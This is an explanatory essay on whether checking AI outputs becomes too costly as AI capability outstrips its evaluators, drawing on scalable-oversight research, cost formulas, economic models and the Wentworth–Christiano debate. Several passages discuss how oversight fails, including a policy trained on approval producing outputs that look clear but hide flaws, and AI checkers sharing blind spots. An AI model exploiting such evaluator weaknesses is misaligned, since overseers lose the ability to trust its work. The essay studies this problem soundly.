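# Whether checking AI outputs becomes too costly as AI outgrows its evaluators

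## What it means for checking cost to outgrow the capability gap

AI companies train and supervise their systems partly by having people rate outputs such as summaries, code and proofs, then using the ratings to change how the systems behave. This works only as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. AI systems already do some tasks better than the people rating them, and researchers disagree about how the cost of checking changes as that lead grows.

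Researchers call the AI system whose outputs are being judged the policy. The evaluator judges those outputs and may be a person, a weaker AI system, or the two together. The capability gap is how far the policy's ability on a task exceeds the evaluator's. A flaw is a defect that would make an informed user reject the output, such as a wrong figure in a financial brief or a security hole in a program.

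Judgments enter training through reinforcement learning, in which a policy produces responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded kinds of response more frequent. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes several sources for the reward. With human feedback, people typically compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. In mathematics and coding, a program can often compare the answer with ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the evaluator's judgment. For open-ended work, developers write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and an AI judge scores the response on each. If the evaluator misses a flaw, the response earns an undeserved reward, and training produces more like it. The same paper argues that training tolerates a fair number of wrong rewards, so the evaluator need not catch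 every flaw. How much it must catch depends on what the output is for.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let evaluators supervise systems more capable than themselves. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace the term to a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, which concerned the effective use of limited human oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) moved the emphasis to systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Much of the confusion about how much effort checking takes comes from switching between these two definitions, one concerned with evaluators' limited time and the other with their lesser skill.

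### Three questions that get confused

There are three questions about checking cost: whether checking an output takes fewer resources than producing it, whether the checking fits a fixed budget, and how checking cost grows as the capability gap widens. Answering one settles very little about the others.

The oldest comparison is between checking an output and producing it. Reviewing a paper takes less time than writing it, and computer science has a formal counterpart in the complexity class NP. Roughly, NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, however long it took to find. Whether a sudoku grid has a solution is one example. Filling in a large grid may take a lot of trial and error, but checking a completed one means reading each row, column and box once. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps grows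 no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, rather than, say, doubling with every extra cell. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check, which is the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, which is largely why checking is easier than producing within that class. Outside it, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. An evaluator can sensibly respond by rejecting any program that doesn't obviously stop and asking for a clearer one. This works only if the policy can put its work into a form the evaluator finds clear, and much of the disagreement is about whether it can do that for a research result or a large code base.

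The work of checking a completed sudoku depends on the size of the grid, not on who filled it in, so a superhuman solver's grid takes no longer to check than a child's. For NP tasks like this, a wider capability gap does not add to the work of checking. This fact matters more to the growth of that work than how checking compares with solving.

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris expects that humans could usually understand any particular AI action if they investigated it for long enough, but that the AI will take too many actions for them to do this every time. The developer therefore has to set an oversight budget per action, and that budget determines which subtle problems go unnoticed. He argues that people picture the wrong case when they imagine humans who could never understand what an AI did.

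Volume alone can exceed such a budget. Ten reviewers working 40 hours a week have 400 hours. If each output takes 2.3 hours to check, they can check about 170 a week, so a policy that produces 1,000 a week gives them far more than they can check, even if no single output has become harder. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the quantity to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a model in which AI labor scales like an industrial process and oversight scales with human time, so the share of work that anyone can verify falls to zero. That would follow even if the cost of checking one output never changed, so it doesn't show whether checking one output gets more expensive.

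Comparisons of verification cost have to hold quality fixed, because an evaluator can always save time by letting more flaws through. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One reads it against the source documents, finds two wrong figures, corrects them and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in. The missed-flaw rate is the share of outputs that still contain a flaw after checking, and verification cost is the evaluator time, expertise and tools needed to bring that rate down to a fixed level.

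### A formula for the cost of checking

Lijo treats checking as a search, borrowing from a theory that the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out in the 1940s. Suppose an output contains a flaw with probability q. If the flaw is there, an evaluator needs an average time κ (the Greek letter kappa) to find it. This average is the search time. Suppose also that the evaluator is equally likely to spot the flaw in any minute of looking, given that it has not turned up yet. Then the chance that it is still hidden after a time V is exp(−V/κ), which falls to about 37% after one κ and about 14% after two. An output slips through with a flaw if it had one to begin with and the search failed, so

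missed-flaw rate = q · exp(−V/κ).

Set this equal to the highest rate anyone will accept, ε (epsilon), and solve for V:

V = κ · ln(q/ε),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If q is already at or below ε, no checking is necessary. Lijo goes on to study an evaluator who chooses how long to check by weighing minutes against damage, whereas here the fixed ε dictates the time.

Doubling κ doubles V, but V falls only with the logarithm of q. A policy that makes ten times fewer mistakes lowers V by 2.3κ, and another tenfold reduction lowers it by only the same amount again, provided ε is low enough that checking is still needed. So better accuracy makes up for harder searching rather poorly. If a policy errs 10% of the time and the acceptable rate is 1%, q has to fall to about 3.2% to keep V the same when the search time doubles, and to about 1.3% when it rises eightfold.

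A policy could become so accurate that q drops below ε and the checking stops, but someone would still have to establish that q is that low. By Lijo's calculation, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is no higher than some small q takes about 3/q audited outputs with no failures. For 1%, that is roughly 300 fully checked outputs on the same kind of task.

The formula assumes that each output has at most one flaw that matters, that repairs introduce no new flaws, and that the search proceeds at a steady rate. These are strong assumptions, and the last is the shakiest. Lijo also tries detection curves on which the search speeds up or slows down over time, and the logarithmic rule no longer holds. Slowing down seems more natural, since obvious flaws surface early and the remaining ones are obscure. On one such curve (a Weibull curve with shape 0.5), getting from 10% flawed to 1% takes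 2.7κ, only slightly more than the 2.3κ under steady searching, but getting to 0.1% takes 10.6κ instead of 4.6κ. Checking cost is still proportional to κ as long as the curve keeps its shape and only stretches, so doubling the average search time doubles the cost.

The evaluator might also never find certain flaws, in which case the cost of reaching a low ε is infinite. Shlegeris distinguishes this inability from a mere lack of budget. In practice, it may be hard to tell a κ of several years from an infinite one.

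### What different growth rates would mean

To say how fast cost grows, we need a measure of how fast the policy improves. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes how METR estimates this from 228 software tasks, each assigned a human completion time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills that AI research needs, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. The horizons' growth rate is less uncertain than their exact values. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data with more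 realistic errors in the human times, the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration and are not a forecast. Suppose a policy does tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours, 10% of its outputs have a flaw, the acceptable missed-flaw rate is 1%, and the search time κ is one hour. Checking then takes 2.3 hours. Now suppose the policy's time horizon doubles three times while the evaluator doesn't improve, and people give the policy correspondingly longer tasks, up to 64 hours, on which it still errs 10% of the time. The new checking time depends on how κ changes.

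| Search time at each doubling of the horizon | Checking time at the start | After one doubling | After two | After three | Checking as a share of the 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 4% |
| Doubles | 2.3 hours | 4.6 hours | 9.2 hours | 18 hours | 29% |
| Quadruples | 2.3 hours | 9.2 hours | 37 hours | 147 hours | 230% |

The middle row shows why it helps to keep the three questions separate. Checking takes 29% of the time a person would need to do the task, both at the start and at the end, so it stays faster than doing the task throughout. But checking an output takes eight times as long after the three doublings, and the same ten reviewers go from checking 170 outputs a week to about 22. In the bottom row, checking takes longer than doing the work by hand, and the reviewers check fewer than three outputs a week.

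In the strict sense, checking cost outgrows the capability gap when it rises by a larger factor than the length of the work does, as in the bottom row. The middle row is the boundary, where both rise by the same factor. The time horizon is only one measure of the gap (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players), but it is convenient because it is in hours, like the cost.

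The illustration also assumes that people respond to a better policy by giving it harder work. If they kept giving it the same 8-hour tasks, q would fall, κ would probably not rise, and checking would take less effort. Claims that checking is getting easier and claims that it is getting harder can both be true if they refer to different work.

### Three competing answers

On one view, the cost rises steeply because longer, newer and more entangled work raises κ. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that a short AI answer can rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, and that a claim an expert assesses in minutes may take a novice days. Some of the expert's skill is tacit, meaning that experts cannot fully put it into words and others acquire it by practice. If judging a policy's work requires skill that no evaluator yet has, the cost includes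 the time needed to acquire it.

The opposing view is that checking cost stays low because the evaluator only has to confirm flaws, not find them. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gives the example of a code base written by a language model. People are bad at finding all the bugs in it, but if another model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier. The assistant does the searching, so the evaluator's κ in the formula shrinks. Two methods build on this idea. Decomposition splits an output into smaller claims that evaluators can check one by one. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The international research agenda *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate among the main techniques but warns that they may not scale to superhuman systems.

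A third answer is that human work shifts from checking the output to checking its specification, the precise statement of what the output must satisfy. A formal proof is written so that a computer can check every step, for example in the language Lean, which takes almost no human time however clever the author was. But a person still has to judge whether the specification is the right one, as Celik and Al-Hashimi point out about AI-generated mathematics. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes the same shift for programming. Once reviewers can no longer judge every change to the code, they judge the decisions and contracts that machines check the changes against, because these are short, stable and far fewer. How much human effort this saves depends on whether specifications stay short as the work grows. If describing what a 64-hour piece of software should do takes eight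 times as much care as describing an 8-hour one, human effort follows the middle row of the table.

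## The case that checking cost rises steeply

People who expect checking to become very expensive usually begin by arguing that AI produces work using chips, which companies can buy in ever larger numbers, while checking requires the attention of experts, who take years to train. As AI takes on longer jobs with bigger consequences, the checker has more to look at and may wait years to learn whether the work was good. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, puts this argument into equations. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without economics by arguing that some things are harder to judge than to make.

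### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu divide the economy into tasks and label each one i. An AI does task i at a cost of

c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C · (A + K_IP)).

H_i is the task's "intrinsic information entropy", roughly how many hard-to-measure things the right answer depends on. Business strategy has a high H_i. K_C is the stock of computing power, A is public knowledge such as published papers, and K_IP is a company's private knowledge, such as records of how its experts handled odd cases. Because compute multiplies knowledge, doubling K_C halves the cost of every task.

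A person checks the result at a cost of

c_H(i) = w(S) · t_fb(i) / S.

S is the checker's stock of experience (S_nm in the paper), and w(S) is the pay for that experience. The feedback latency, t_fb, is the time until the truth about an outcome is known. Catalini, Hui and Wu count the whole latency as a cost, even if the checker reads for only ten minutes, because they treat the checker as liable for an error until it shows. Dividing by S represents an expert's ability to foresee an outcome without waiting for it.

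An AI gets a task when c_A is below the human wage. People can afford to check it when c_H is below a budget B, the most that anyone will pay for checking. If m_A is the share of tasks that pass the first test and m_H the share that pass the second, the measurability gap is

Δm = m_A − m_H.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert earns $200 an hour and has four times a novice's experience, so S is 4, and that the budget B is $1,000. Two jobs would each take a person an hour. One is writing code whose errors show up within two seconds, when a compiler tries to translate it into a form the computer can run. The other is choosing a start-up to invest in, which turns out well or badly after seven years, or about 14,000 working hours.

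| Job | Time until an error shows | Cost to check | AI's cost to do it today | AI's cost after compute doubles three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with compiler errors | 2 seconds | 3 cents | $2 | 25 cents |
| Investment choice | 7 years | $700,000 | $800 | $100 |

Today a person makes the investment choice, because that costs $200 and using the AI costs $800. After three doublings of compute, the AI makes the choice for $100, but nobody can afford to check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this region of cheap work and unaffordable checking the "Runaway Risk Zone", which the code never enters.

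The same thing happens across the economy. Suppose AI can cheaply do 30% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, so the gap is minus 20 points. In the paper's simplest version, the share AI can do doubles with each doubling of compute until it reaches 100%, while the share people can check stays at 50%. After two doublings, the gap is plus 50 points and half of what AI does goes unchecked.

Catalini, Hui and Wu add that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short bursts of code, which people can check in seconds. If they are right that these products caught on because they were easy to check, most people's experience of checking AI comes from tasks where checking is unusually easy.

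### How much the equations establish

The paper's one-line proof that the gap widens depends entirely on the empirical assumption that compute affects c_A but not c_H. The paper gives reasons for this assumption (people have limited time, and expertise takes years) but does not measure checking costs over time.

The assumption also doesn't establish the steep rise in checking cost that the equations might seem to imply, because nothing in c_H depends on how capable the policy is. MIT Sloan, Catalini's business school, summarizes the paper as a race between a "nosediving" cost of automation and a "stubborn plateau" for verification, which means a flat checking cost. The paper's short abstract is weaker still, claiming only that the cost to automate falls faster than the cost to verify.

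c_H can rise only if one of its three parts changes, and latency is the most likely to. If AI takes on longer jobs, and mistakes in longer jobs take proportionally longer to appear, then checking cost doubles when the length of the work doubles. By the strict definition, checking cost then grows only as fast as the capability gap.

Catalini, Hui and Wu expect AI to take the entry-level jobs in which people learn to become experts. Experience (S) could therefore also shrink, which would raise the cost of checking everything.

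Pay could also rise faster than skill. In an extension, the paper sets w(S) = w₀ · S^ζ, where w₀ is a base wage and ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. With ζ at 1.5, someone with four times the experience earns eight times as much and needs a quarter of the time, so the check costs twice as much. This seems to conflict with the worry about disappearing experts, because if the most experienced checkers cost the most per check, losing them lowers c_H. Both could hold if scarcity itself drives up wages, a possibility that Catalini, Hui and Wu mention without solving for the resulting wages.

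c_H is also a limited measure of verification cost because it contains no error rate or standard of quality, so it is the same for a quick skim and a full audit of the same output. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the level of checking explicitly, as a number s between 0 and 1 that a worker chooses when handing a task to AI. A cost function converts s into effort. In one of the paper's examples, s + s²/2, raising s from 0.5 to 1 increases the effort from 0.625 to 1.5, or 2.4 times. If the worker finds an error, redoing the task takes extra effort. A small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can then switch the best choice from checked to unchecked delegation, so checking may stop suddenly instead of gradually taking more effort.

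The other problem is that feedback latency differs from search time. A wrong figure in a financial brief might cause no trouble for years, but a reader with the source documents can find it in half an hour. For flaws like that, c_H greatly overstates the cost of checking. It suits the start-up investment much better, because reading can't settle whether the company will succeed. Catalini, Hui and Wu accept some of this, distinguishing "easy" verification, such as confirming a mathematical proof without knowing how the AI found it, from "shaky" verification, as when chemists made thalidomide before anyone could establish its long-term side effects.

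Neither equation includes the length of the output. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on scientific discovery by AI, has a simple cost model with a parameter, β (beta), that lets checking effort grow faster than length. If effort grew as length to the power 1.5, an output eight times as long would take about 23 times the effort to check. That would be outgrowing in the strict sense, and the rate of discovery would then depend mainly on how much checking people could do. But β only represents a possibility, and the paper does not estimate it.

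### When AI does the checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu also consider companies that use AI to check AI. The cost of checking becomes whichever is smaller, the human cost or the machine cost:

c_H*(i) = min( w · t_fb(i)/S , ξ/K_C ).

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the amount of computation that a check requires. Since K_C is in the denominator, more compute now makes checking cheaper. The total cost of a check can't exceed the price of having a machine do it, and that price falls as compute grows. If an AI check costs $4,000 today, checking the investment choice costs $4,000 instead of $700,000. After three doublings of compute it costs $500, which is within the $1,000 budget, so the gap closes instead of widening.

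They regard this as an illusion, since the AI that checks may share blind spots with the AI that did the work. They represent the danger with a multiplier on how fast AI systems drift from what people want, which they set much greater than 1 without estimating it. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds in this version only if the multiplier is large. It also depends on what counts as checking. Verification cost is the cost of checking at a fixed rate of missed flaws, so a check that uses fewer resources but misses more flaws doesn't lower it.

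The variant has the opposite fault, because ξ/K_C contains no latency. It implies that spending on electricity for compute can replace seven years of waiting. That makes sense only if an AI can predict how the start-up will do, and if it could do that reliably, there would be little left to check. For most tasks, the truth presumably lies between the two formulas. Compute can shorten the wait when someone can run a test or a simulation, but it helps much less otherwise. Catalini, Hui and Wu list better monitoring tools among the ways to reduce latency, though as something society has to invest in.

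Machine checking also adds to the cost of AI work. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, calculates that an agent that checks every step of its own work costs 3.0 to 3.9 times as much as one with no checker. With a small, locally run model as the checker, it costs 2.1 to 2.3 times as much. These multiples support the claim that checking cost rises steeply only if they increase as the work gets harder. In the equations above they would not, because c_A and ξ/K_C both fall in proportion to compute.

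### Things that are harder to judge than to make

Another argument, separate from the economic one about who pays for checking and how long they wait, is that judging work can be harder than producing it. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes an everyday version of this in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article that the Kansas Press Association carried. She compares generative AI to a very fast and polished intern whose good and bad work sound equally confident, so the supervisor has few clues about where to look. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes her point that people generally know when something they are making is done but find it less obvious when to stop checking. These are an expert's observations, without timings to show how large the effect is.

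In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short post from 2022, Wentworth traces the common belief that checking is easier than producing to problems in NP. Solutions to those problems are easy to check by definition, he argues, so they don't show that checking is easier in general.

His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a procedure D could. Then someone could write a program T that reads any program's code and runs D to check whether that program halts when given its own code. T runs forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When T is given its own code, it therefore halts exactly when D outputs that it doesn't. D is wrong about T, so D can't exist.

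The proof shows that no single procedure can judge every program. A particular program may still be easy to judge, as the print-a-word program is. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth emphasizes the word "every", because the producer can choose to stay within cases it understands, while the checker has to handle whatever arrives. For example, a programmer who wants secure software can avoid every feature that seems risky, but an auditor who receives someone else's program has to consider every input that an attacker might send. Wentworth thinks this is why writing secure software is easier than establishing that a given piece of software is secure.

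He also addresses the everyday evidence, arguing that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing a problem meant a death sentence, he says, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who takes the optimistic side, replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either.

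Under the formula V = κ · ln(q/ε), the effort of reviewing depends on how strict the standard is. If 10% of papers have a serious flaw (q) and a journal will tolerate 5% (ε), reviewing a paper takes about 0.7κ. If the journal will tolerate only one flawed paper in 10,000, the same reviewer needs 6.9κ for the same paper, ten times as much. So reviewing is easy partly because the standard is lenient, and high-stakes work will need a stricter one. But a stricter standard raises the effort only once, and gives no reason for it to keep rising as the policy improves.

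### Sending it back

Christiano's main objection is that a checker can reject anything they can't follow. He compares the halting example to asking someone for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a 12-inch pile is easy, but deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes precise instruments and a philosophical discussion of what "tall" means. The sensible response is to ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if someone submits a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one, the checker can say "try again" without working out whether it will ever stop.

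A related reply is that people only have to check particular outputs. One commenter argued that it is lopsided to compare writing one program that halts with judging whether every program halts, because listing all the programs that halt is also impossible.

Sending back outputs that are too unclear to check need not take much time. Suppose an evaluator can spot such an output in ten minutes, and a proper check takes 2.3 hours. Even if nine outputs in ten go back, the evaluator spends 90 minutes on rejections for every output that gets a full check, or about 3.8 hours in all. But the rule can reduce capability, because if no evaluator can follow the policy's best work, the evaluator has to settle for its second-best.

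Another option is to make the producer hand over evidence. A computer can multiply two prime numbers of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm how it was made, and RSA encryption relies on that being hard. If the producer supplies the two primes, the checker only has to multiply them. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made the more general point that for a fixed yes-or-no question, if any form of proof is allowed, checking never has to be harder than producing, since the checker can always rerun the producer's method.

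This limits how much time verification can take, since nobody would spend 147 hours checking a job they could do by hand in 64. But the limit holds only if the evaluator can do the job or can trust whatever reruns it, and both are doubtful when the AI is much more capable than the evaluator.

Some claims are also hard to support with short evidence. Pointing to a security hole is enough to show that a program has one, but there may be no short way to show that it has none, because that claim covers every possible input. "This plan contains no hidden harm" is the same kind of claim. Much of what people want to know about an AI's work has this form.

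Wentworth argues that "try again" fails against an adversary. The rule protects evaluators from outputs they know they can't follow, but not from outputs that look clear and contain a flaw. A producer that optimizes for approval will look for those even if it intends no harm, because training rewards whatever evaluators accept. Christiano grants that such outputs could exist, but expects that someone could then point out the trick. That defence relies on having a good critic.

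I think the halting example stops being useful at this point. It shows that checking can be harder than producing, which few people now dispute, but it doesn't account for how capable the producer is. Checking cost would rise with the capability gap if a wider gap led to more outputs that look clear to the evaluator but aren't. Mathematics can't settle whether that happens, because it depends on AI systems and the people who judge them. Wentworth has a broader reason to believe it does. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that people who delegate often don't understand what they want or know what to pay attention to, a failure he also sees in most consumer goods.

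### Four things that lengthen the search

These arguments point to four drivers of search time, κ. The first is the complexity of the output, since longer or more intricate work has more places where a flaw could be. The second is the time it takes to acquire expertise. When no available evaluator can recognize the flaw, the search can't begin until somebody has learned enough to do so. The third is tacit knowledge, which makes that learning slow and hard to share because experts can't turn a skill into a checklist for novices if they can't put it into words. The fourth is interdependence among claims, since claims that are each fine alone may be wrong in combination. Ten claims form 45 pairs and 80 claims form 3,160, so eight times as many claims can mean 70 times as many pairs to consider.

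The case for a steep rise rests on these factors multiplying. If an output is eight times as long, with eight times as many places to look, and each place takes twice as long to judge because the evaluators know the subject less well, the search takes 16 times as long. That doesn't include checking how the claims fit together. If the search took one hour for an eight-hour task, 10% of outputs are flawed, and the acceptable rate is 1%, checking the 64-hour version takes about 37 hours. This is 58% of the time the work would take by hand, up from 29% for the eight-hour task.

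## The case that checking stays cheap

The 37-hour estimate assumes that evaluators search the whole output with nothing to guide them. Some researchers think evaluators can avoid most of that search by requiring evidence along with the work, and note that people often judge things they could never have made. Paul Christiano made the strongest statement of this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to the AI-risk pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, listed the same idea among five reasons for optimism in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Jason Wei, an AI researcher, argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) that AI will improve fastest at work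 that is easy to check.

### Checking a far stronger prover

The theoretical support starts from problems in NP, where a short piece of evidence is enough to confirm an answer, however hard that evidence was to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that an unreliable AI is tolerable on such problems. Even if only one attempt in a thousand is right, a program can quickly reject the rest.

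Some true claims have no obvious short evidence. A mathematical graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same (isomorphic) if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Someone can show that two graphs are the same by supplying the renumbering. Showing that they differ seems to require ruling out every renumbering, and 20 points allow about 2.4 billion billion of them.

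Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, replace a written proof with questions and answers. A verifier with little computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier chooses the questions partly at random and accepts a tiny chance of believing something false. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson designed an interactive proof that two graphs differ in structure. Below, the policy is the prover and the evaluator is the verifier.

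Suppose graph A is a ring of six points and graph B is two separate triangles. Each has six points and six lines, with two lines at every point. The policy claims that A and B differ. Anyone can see this in such a small case, but the steps are the same for graphs with thousands of points:

1. The evaluator secretly flips a coin and picks A for heads or B for tails.
2. The evaluator renumbers the points of that graph at random and sends the policy the new list of lines.
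3. The policy answers "A" or "B".
4. If the answer doesn't match the coin, the evaluator rejects the claim.

If the list is 1–4, 4–2, 2–6, 6–3, 3–5, 5–1, the lines pass through all six points and return to the start, so the policy answers "A". If the list is 1–5, 5–2, 2–1, 3–4, 4–6, 6–3, the lines return to the start after three points, so it answers "B". A policy that can tell the graphs apart gets every round right.

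Now suppose the claim is false, because A and B are both six-point rings with different numbering. The evaluator sends a randomly numbered ring whichever way the coin lands, so the list contains no information about the coin and the policy can only guess. Its chance of getting through one round is 1 in 2, which falls to 1 in 128 for seven rounds and about 1 in a million for 20. To reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to ε, the evaluator needs log₂(1/ε) rounds, however wide the capability gap is.

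In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer could answer, however long it took, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One such question is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Writing out the winning strategy could take more pages than anyone could read. Shamir's protocol turns the claim into one about polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x. The verifier then tests the prover's answers at random numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few numbers, so the verifier almost always catches a false answer. Debate draws on the same theory.

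These theorems protect an evaluator from a dishonest prover of any ability, which makes them the best theoretical reason to expect checking to take little effort. But they apply only to precisely defined claims. In the example, the evaluator had both graphs and knew exactly what "differ" meant, whereas "this plan will not harm anyone" is not precisely defined. A commenter under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argued that for most real problems, the obstacle is that nobody knows how to verify a solution, and more computing power wouldn't help.

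The theorems also assume a prover that can answer the questions. A cheat fails however capable it is, but a truthful policy can also fail if it can't show what it knows. Leike imagines a policy whose code relies on a hunch that some number is prime. If the policy offers no evidence, the evaluator should reject the code even if the hunch is right, and may have to use much slower code instead. Leike calls this loss an alignment tax. He grants that it could be substantial but thinks automated research could bear it.

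The evaluator's work still grows with the size of the claim, since renumbering a graph with eight times as many lines takes about eight times as long. The extra time is small when a computer does the work. If a person has to read the claim, checking time grows at least in proportion to its length.

### Judging work one could not do

Everyday experience suggests that checking is also easier than doing for many of the vaguer claims that the theorems leave out. Leike points out that the audience at a football match can tell who is ahead, though hardly any of them could play at that level, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies evaluate employees in a fraction of the time the employees spend working, and without this ability they would have no sensible basis for promoting or firing anyone. Christiano adds that inventing general relativity was much harder than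 confirming that it explains existing measurements, and that building a quantum computer is much harder than establishing that it works.

Most of these examples compare the effort of checking with the effort of producing, which doesn't show how the effort of checking grows, but sport does offer evidence on that. A beginner can see who won a chess game between grandmasters as easily as one between children, because the game ends in a result that anyone can see under the rules. But judging whether a player's 20th move was good gets harder as the players get better, and Leike concedes that evaluating a chess position can be difficult.

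Christiano attaches similar conditions to his examples. He says judging software is easier than writing it if the judge can use the program, get clear explanations and have the programmer write good tests. Judging a quantum computer is easy for someone who can run experiments on it. Leike leaves open how much of this advantage remains without such feedback. If an AI's code might attack the computer it runs on, the evaluator can't simply run it, and rewriting the code from scratch might be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

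Leike's best numerical evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing one takes 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet two committees that judged the same papers independently agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. So reviewing took about 1% as much time as writing and still gave a real signal.

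That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. At 77% agreement, each committee rejects nearly half of what the other accepts. The committees can also agree on a paper because both missed the same flaw. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map until Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later. The NeurIPS results therefore show that a small amount of checking works at a lenient standard, but not how much more checking it would take to bring the missed-flaw rate down to 1%.

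Leike acknowledges exceptions to his principle. Signing one's name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted dog. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* he says that what matters is whether the exceptions include the work people care about, and claims that academic research, including alignment research, isn't one of them. He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and research by humans alone would be hopeless too. This is a good reason to think that peers can judge one another, but weaker support for people judging an AI that knows much more than they do.

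However, his plan doesn't require checking to stay easy forever. He only wants an AI that can do alignment research, and he expects people to discard any work they can't rigorously evaluate. The AI's results would then help people supervise its successors. This makes the view easier to defend, since the capability gap only has to stay manageable for a limited time.

### Refrigerators and contractors' code

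Wentworth thinks everyday evidence suggests the opposite. He says that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find defects that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when he bought it, so the maker had no reason to fix them. One of his examples is a desk arrangement that puts his neck at a slightly awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, and his neck hurts hours later. A buyer can easily check that a chair holds a person up, but some other properties that matter are harder to check.

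He extends this argument to choosing a refrigerator. To check whether a particular model is the best one for him, he would need to know what he values in the long run, and he doesn't know that precisely enough to write a test for it. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that this refrigerator was the best, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about him. An interactive proof wouldn't help, because the difficulty is in stating the claim to be proved.

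Contractors' work raises the same problem. Suppose Wentworth outsources part of an app, receives a large amount of code, and wants to know that it does what he intended and has no security holes. Formal verification tools are meant to check both, but he says that specifying what he wants in their language takes at least as much work as writing the code.

Seeing the final result doesn't always help either. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers each making one part of an expensive product that gets a single launch. The launch fails, and the worker who made a connector can't tell whether it caused the failure. Visible results make checking easy only if they also show which piece of work was at fault.

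A commenter who sides with Christiano replied that Wentworth is attacking the wrong claim. Christiano claimed only that checking is easier than making, the commenter said, so hidden flaws in a refrigerator matter only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter noted that popular products often contain clever ideas the buyer would never have thought of, and that relying on other people's work is much of what makes civilization possible. These are good reasons to keep delegating, but checking could become very hard and still be easier than making. Someone could therefore accept Christiano's claim and also expect the effort of checking to rise steeply.

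A stronger reply is that someone else can point out the hidden flaw. Even the sore neck arguably fits, since a person who knows about posture might see at once that the screen is too low, and the owner could test that by raising it. Christiano applies this to security holes in code, which are hard to find but usually easy to confirm once someone has correctly pointed them out. He asked for an example of one that is really hard to confirm.

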